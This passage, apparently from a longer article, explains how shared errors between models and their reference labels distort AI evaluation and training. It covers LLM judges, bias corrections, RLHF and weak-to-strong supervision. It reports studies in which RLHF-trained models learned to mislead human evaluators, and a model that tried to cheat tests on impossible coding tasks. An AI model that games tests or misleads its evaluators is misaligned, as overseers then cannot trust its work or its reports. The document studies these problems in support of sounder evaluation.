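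CARE relies on the assumption that quality affects the panel's scores more than anything else the judges have in common. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method may label length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers where the assumption is in doubt. Those ratings could expose a bias that only the LLMs have, but not one that the human raters share.

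Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study how a reviewer chooses, after each new verdict, between accepting the current label, asking for another review, getting a new label and paying for arbitration. They prove that someone who treats reviews as independent can become increasingly certain of a wrong label. Suppose an unbiased reviewer endorses a correct label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds that the label is correct by four, and each rejection divides them by four. But if all the reviewers share a bias that makes them endorse a particular wrong label 80% of the time, ten reviews will typically produce eight endorsements and two rejections. Even odds would then become 4,096 to 1 in favour of the wrong label.

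JABER tracks two explanations for these endorsements: the label is correct and there is no bias, or the label is wrong and the bias is present. In the example, both predict the same reviews, which Yang and colleagues call *aliasing*. If the evaluator initially gives the label a 50% chance of being correct and the bias a 20% chance of being present, the probability that the label is correct will settle at 80%, even as more reviews arrive. Only evidence that the bias affects differently can separate the two explanations.

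Something close to aliasing happens with real judges. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, a dataset of human preferences between answers, follow-up judgements supported the initial choice in 68.8% of cases when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so they gave the evaluator almost no information about whether the choice was right.

Yang and colleagues also ran JABER on 40 factual claims, eight of which started with a wrong label. The reviewing models read a background account that could be misleading, while a separate model arbitrated without seeing it. In one case, the account misdated the publication of *The Hobbit* by a day, and both a review and a new label followed it. JABER's estimated probability that the wrong label was correct rose to 76%, but it still requested arbitration, which restored the right label. It ended with no errors on the 40 claims, while the version that assumed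 independence made one. Several simpler rules also made none, so JABER's advantage over them was its lower cost, which one fixed sequence of steps matched. The researchers had planted the bias themselves and calibrated the method on 16 similar claims, whereas an evaluator who has never suspected a bias can't include it in the model.

### How many labels an LLM judge can save

With correct labels for a random sample of cases, the evaluator doesn't have to model the errors. An LLM judge scores a large number of answers, experts check a few others that the judge has also scored, and the evaluator adjusts for the judge's average error:

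corrected score = judge's average on the unchecked answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on the checked answers

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 unchecked answers. On 200 checked answers it passes 82%, while the experts pass 74%. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high, so the corrected score is 72%. This method, *prediction-powered inference*, works whether or not the judge and the evaluated model share errors, because the checked sample measures the net effect of the judge's errors.

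In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if a judge giving pass-or-fail verdicts is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. Even with unlimited verdicts from such a judge, the 200 labels in the example would be worth at most 400 labels without it.

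The number of labels saved depends on the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best method reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the square of this correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels. In experiments with exam questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues saved more than half of the labels only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. But evaluators most need help with new models, which are often better than any available judge.

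Leaving the judge's scores uncorrected can be much worse. Suppose a judge's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and every model being compared is right whenever the judge is. Dorner and colleagues show that the ranking is then exactly reversed, because any further question a model gets right is one the judge got wrong, so it counts as an error, as it did for Model B.

The method also requires the experts' labels to be correct. If the experts share the model's errors, the corrected score will be a good estimate of agreement with the experts, but it will still count the shared errors as correct.

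### A bound that allows for any shared errors

Evaluators often have no checked sample for the model they are evaluating. They may know only its agreement score and roughly how often the reference standard is wrong. For instance, a dataset's creators might have checked 200 randomly chosen labels, found 20 errors and published only the total. The estimated error rate would then be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 15%.

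These two figures still limit the model's true accuracy. Let *A* be the agreement score and *r* the reference's error rate.

- The model is right whenever it matches a correct label. Matches with wrong labels make up at most a share *r* of all cases, so the model's accuracy is at least A − r.
- Whenever the model is right, either it matches the label or the label is wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most A + r.

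Together these give

A − r ≤ true accuracy ≤ A + r

With 88% agreement and a reference error rate of up to 15%, true accuracy lies between 73% and 100% (the formula gives 103%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%). This range holds for any number of possible answers and any pattern of errors. It will be wrong only if the reference error rate exceeds 15% or some cases have no single correct answer. Sampling error in the agreement score would widen the range a little.

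For yes-or-no judgements, the agreement formula shows where in this range the model falls. If the reference is wrong on exactly 15% of cases, the answer depends on how many of its errors the model repeats:

| Share of the reference's errors that the model repeats | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% (the lowest possible here) | 97% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 75% | 80.5% |
| 100% | 73% |

Evidence from perturbation tests or a small checked sample can make some of these rows more plausible than others, even if it is too weak to support a correction.

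Comparisons between models are even less certain. One model might repeat all of the reference's errors and another none, so the gap in their true accuracy can differ from the gap in their scores by up to 2r. Dorner and colleagues derive the equivalent result for LLM judges. A judge's verdicts would have to match the truth more than 99% of the time to guarantee the right order for models two percentage points apart without further assumptions.

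### Choosing which cases to recheck

An evaluator with a limited budget for expert review can overstate a model's accuracy by spending it only on cases where the model and the raters disagree, because this misses the errors they share. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 cases, and an independent expert reviews the other 100 and sides with the model on 60. The evaluator counts the 900 agreed cases as correct, adds the 60, and reports an accuracy of 96%. If the model and the raters are both wrong on 100 of the 900, the true figure is 86%.

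| | Cases | Counted as correct | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and raters agree | 900 | 900 | 800 |
| They disagree | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 (96%) | 860 (86%) |

The expert reviews only cases where the model and the raters disagree, which are already counted against the model, so the review can raise the model's initial score of 90% but never lower it. When there are only two possible answers, the review also misses every shared error, because the model and the raters give the same answer whenever both are wrong.

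Reviewing a random sample of the agreed cases fixes this. If the expert also reviews 100 of the 900 and finds 11 wrong, the evaluator can estimate that about 99 of the 900 are wrong and that the model's accuracy is about 86%. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a larger sample is worthwhile if the evaluator needs a more precise estimate.

Rechecking only the cases where two models disagree does work for ranking them. When they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where their answers differ. Suppose two models differ on 150 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an expert sides with the first on 90 and the second on 60. The first is then more accurate by 3 percentage points on those 1,000 cases, however many of the other 850 they both got wrong. The evaluator learns the ranking from 150 reviews instead of 1,000,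 but doesn't learn how accurate either model is.

The expert must not share the errors of either model. In the invented case at the beginning, the original raters would side with Model A on every confident falsehood. The expert also should not know which model gave each answer.

### What an evaluation report should state

Readers can allow for a flawed standard only if they know how the evaluator produced it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 reference items for code quality. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is agreement with a model. An evaluation report should give details of this kind, including:

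- the criterion, and how many cases the evaluator set aside as indeterminate;
- who or what produced the labels, what evidence they had, and whether they had seen the model's answers;
- the agreement score, under that name and not "accuracy";
- the reference standard's estimated error rate, and who measured it on which cases;
- the range of true accuracy that this error rate allows;
- which shared errors the evaluator tested for, and which suspected ones remain untested;
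- any statistical correction, with the uncorrected figure and the assumptions about how errors are related;
- how the evaluator chose the cases for expert review, and whether the expert knew whose answers they were;
- whether the ranking of models changes under another defensible standard.

For the model with 88% agreement, the main result could read: "The model agreed with the majority of raters on 88% of cases. Based on an audit, we estimate that the raters are wrong on up to 15% of cases, so the model's true accuracy could be from 73% to 100%. Both the model and the raters accepted more answers when the wording was confident, and we have not measured how often this led both to err on the same cases."

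## What goes wrong when models are selected or trained on a shared standard

A flawed score does more harm when a developer uses it to choose which model to release, or trains a model to raise it, because the raters' errors then shape the model as well as its evaluation.

### Keeping the highest score, round after round

Suppose a new model sorts the 1,000 answers in the invented case. It is right on 720 of the 800 ordinary answers. The raters accept all 200 confident falsehoods, and the model accepts 100 of them. Its agreement score and its true accuracy are both 82%.

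In each round the developer tries two changes. The first corrects 10 mistakes on ordinary answers, which adds one point to both the score and the accuracy. The second makes the model accept 20 more confident falsehoods, which adds two points to the score and takes two from the accuracy. The developer keeps whichever change raises the score more.

| Rounds | Confident falsehoods accepted | Agreement score | True accuracy |
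|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 82% | 82% |
| 1 | 120 | 84% | 80% |
| 3 | 160 | 88% | 76% |
| 5 | 200 | 92% | 72% |

After five rounds, the score exceeds the accuracy by 20 points, the most that the raters' 20% error rate allows. Real changes rarely have such regular effects, but a developer who tries hundreds of variants will probably find some that score higher by matching the raters' mistakes.

A rule that requires 85% agreement before release would approve this model and reject Model B, which is always right. Users may eventually complain about the approved model's mistakes, but nobody will find out what Model B would have got right, because it won't be released.

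### How training can amplify a bias

Many developers train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses. The developer trains a *reward model* to predict the raters' preferences, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The usual method assumes that each response has a hidden value, *v*, and that

P(a rater prefers response 1) = logistic(β(v₁ − v₂))

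The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and β describes how consistently raters choose the better response. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically keep β fixed and so treat raters' departures from the true values as random noise.

Suppose 75% of raters prefer a confident falsehood to a correct but hesitant answer. The formula fits their choices if β(v₁ − v₂) is about 1.1, so the reward model scores the falsehood higher. A chatbot trained only to maximise the reward will give the falsehood every time, rather than 75% of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from its starting point, which weakens this effect.

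Horter and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a bias influenced each preference, and they lower the parameter β when the estimate is high so that the comparison counts for less. They tested this on questions designed to elicit cognitive biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. The resulting models chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained the usual way. But the researchers knew which biases the questions contained and used known answers to tune the method. If the language model shares a bias with the raters, the method may give the biased comparisons full weight.

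The usual test of a reward model, pairwise accuracy (how often it ranks the preferred response first), may not expose bad labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted increasing shares of the training labels. The reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of them were wrong, but pairwise accuracy hardly changed. Asking raters to look again may not help much either. When Wu secretly swapped people's stated preferences, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

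### Did training teach models to mislead evaluators?

If training rewards whatever raters approve, the mistakes that remain should be the ones raters don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. In the other, the model wrote a program, and automatic tests, 34 on average, were used to check whether it worked.

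For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The verdicts correlated with the truth at only 0.49.

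The researchers then paid 35 freelancers and 10 students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The freelancers had three minutes per story question and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
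| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, though it often failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem lay in the reward.

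Later work casts doubt on how realistic that reward was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the story at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward mainly by sounding convincing.

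Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward. With roughly the original setup, they also found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

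Wen's team replies in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, that many companies also shorten texts in training and that real evaluators often have no time to check a long source. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

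People became worse at judging these models, which the critique doesn't dispute. But the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. It shows more convincingly what can happen when whoever gives the reward can't see the evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in another setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, while unverified claims, empty rhetoric and two other kinds of misleading language became more common on one of its benchmarks.

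### Strong models and weak supervisors

Training on flawed labels doesn't always reproduce the flaws. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model in place of human raters:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new cases.
2. They trained a much stronger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to show the best result they could expect.

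When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks using labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically closed about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of a copy of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. For example, if the weaker model were right 60% of the time and the copy 90%, GPT-4 would reach 75%. A training method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident predictions closed nearly 80% of the gap. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer.

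The students still copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared errors. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, and errors that were harder to imitate did less damage.

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find human errors easier to imitate than GPT-4 found the errors of the small model that supervised it. Language models train on vast amounts of human writing and so become good at predicting what people will say, but GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes. The experiments may therefore overstate how well human supervision would work.

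According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. Suppose one group of raters mislabels a random 20% of cases, while another mislabels only the 10% that are confident falsehoods. With enough cases, a student can average out the first group's errors and come close to 100% accuracy, but a student trained on the second group's labels can learn to accept confident falsehoods and stay at 90%.

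Training length may matter too. One explanation listed in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) is that training sometimes stops before the student has fully absorbed its supervisor's errors. A developer who keeps training until agreement with the labels stops rising could lose that advantage.

Students can also do worse than their supervisors. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that this often happened when the data changed between training and testing. Their remedy learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors, and beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the cases where it is most confident. Neither remedy is likely to remove an error that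 every supervisor makes and the student confidently repeats. *Trust Functions* (2026), which presents a method for learning when to trust a weak supervisor, notes a persistent gap between weakly supervised models and models trained on correct labels.

### Labels that drift towards the model

The confirmation-bias experiments suggest that raters who see a model's answer first may keep its mistakes. If the developer then trains the next model on their labels, these mistakes can accumulate.

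Suppose a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 cases. Raters edit its answers to produce the labels, correcting 100 of the errors and missing the other 100. The model agrees with the labels on 90% of cases, although its true accuracy is 80%. The developer trains a second model on the labels, and it learns to make only the kinds of mistake that the raters missed. When raters edit its answers to 1,000 new cases, they find nothing to correct, so the second model scores 100% although its true accuracy is 90%.

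A competitor's model that is right on 95% of the new cases will score only 85% against these labels if all its errors are on cases the labels get right. The process still looks like a success, because the labels are now more accurate than the first model was.

An AI-written answer key can cause the same problem without any raters. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4's reference answers to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot benchmark. They found 15 of the answers wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3.

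A shared standard can also make it hard to tell whether a safeguard works. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested automated assessments of synthetic job-interview answers against references that an AI had helped to produce and no independent human had adjudicated. One safeguard withheld 11 recommendations, 10 of which had agreed with the references. The safeguard looks overcautious if the references are right, but if they share the assessing model's errors, it may have been right to withhold some of those 10. Alsayed reports "disagreement" instead of error for this reason, and makes no claim about real hiring.

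### An argument about automated safety research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply similar reasoning to plans for AI agents to do more of the research on making AI safe. The UK AI Security Institute paper presents an argument, not experimental results. They assume that the agents are not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and ask whether the agents' research could still wrongly convince people that a later, more capable system is safe.

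Some tasks, which the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much can be inferred from an honesty test about a system too dangerous to test in real use. The paper argues that agents trained on human approval will tend to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so their remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most fields, but in safety research a mistaken assurance could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before the mistake is found.

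Agents may also make errors that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Once a reviewer approves such an error, it becomes a shared error too.

Combining many studies may not help, because agents with the same training can rely on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose ten studies all report that a system is safe, and each had a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. If they all depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, that chance is at least 5%.

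Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports of serious errors in current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. But they say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so these reports don't show that errors are already concentrating where reviewers miss them. To measure the problem, they suggest using tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, and completed research whose results the agents haven't seen.

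### Why evaluators still need human judgements

For many tasks, human ratings remain the best check available. No later outcome will show whether a reply was kind or a summary was useful, and people's opinions are the most direct evidence there is. People can also find errors in other people's judgements. Wen and colleagues could measure the mistakes of evaluators who had three minutes per question only because other people had worked without a time limit.

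Replacing people with LLM judges can make these problems worse, especially on hard questions. Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with a human-written reference answer for comparison. LLM judges then marked the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written one.

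The table shows agreement with the analysts, where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Reference | All questions | Questions the judge got wrong itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | Human-written | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Its own answer | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human-written | 0.78 | 0.72 |

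A much smaller judge given human-written references agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did when given AI-written ones. Newer judges can answer more of these questions, but they will have the same difficulty with questions beyond their ability.

The analysts and the judges used the same human-written references, so a mistake in a reference could have misled both and counted as agreement. The researchers had each new reference answer checked at least twice, and each new question took about an hour to create. The study therefore supports careful human work more than it supports quick human ratings.

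### Recognising a standard that has failed

A model that agrees with raters more than they agree with each other may have learned their shared errors, or it may be more accurate than they are. For example, two raters who each err independently on 20% of yes-or-no cases agree on 68% of them, while a perfect model agrees with each rater on 80%.

A model that agrees with individual raters above a certain rate must share some of their errors. Suppose every case has one correct answer and two raters agree on a share *a* of cases, on average. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the average rater is wrong on at least (1 − a)/2 of the cases. A model that shares none of the raters' errors can agree with a rater only when that rater is right, so its average agreement with individual raters can't exceed (1 + a)/2, which is 84% in this example.

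This test requires comparable figures. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, an LLM judge matched the human majority 87.2% of the time, while the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.238. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.238 is adjusted for chance and the 87.2% covers only the 39 of 90 comparisons that had both a clear human majority and a judge's verdict that didn't depend on the order of the proposals.

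When a model's agreement with the shared standard rises but its accuracy on an independent test does not, the test may be too small. With 200 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of that size.

Raters may also have no settled opinion to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that identical content received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests repeating items and randomising their order.

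| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with individual raters more than they agree with each other | Random errors by the raters, or errors the model shares with them | Calculate (1 + a)/2, then score the model and raters on independently established answers |
| Agreement rises with each version while an independent test stays flat | The model is learning the raters' errors, or the test is too small | Enlarge the test, and give experts a random sample of newly approved outputs and unlimited time |
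| Raters approve a growing share of wrong outputs | Training has left the errors they don't notice | Measure this share for every version, using cases with known answers |
| A model that does better on other tests scores lower | The standard penalises correct answers, or the model is worse at this task | Have an independent expert review, blind, the cases where the old and new models differ |
| Scores approach 100% after raters start editing a model's answers | Raters are keeping the model's mistakes | Have other raters label a random sample without AI help, and compare the scores |
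| An LLM judge agrees with people overall but not on hard questions | The judge can't answer those questions itself | Report them separately, and supply verified human-written references |
| A reward model's pairwise accuracy stays the same when some labels are deliberately reversed | The measure is insensitive to bad labels | Measure how far the reward gap between good and bad responses shrinks |
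| Raters give the same item different ratings | They have no settled opinion, or order affects them | Repeat items after a delay, and randomise the order |
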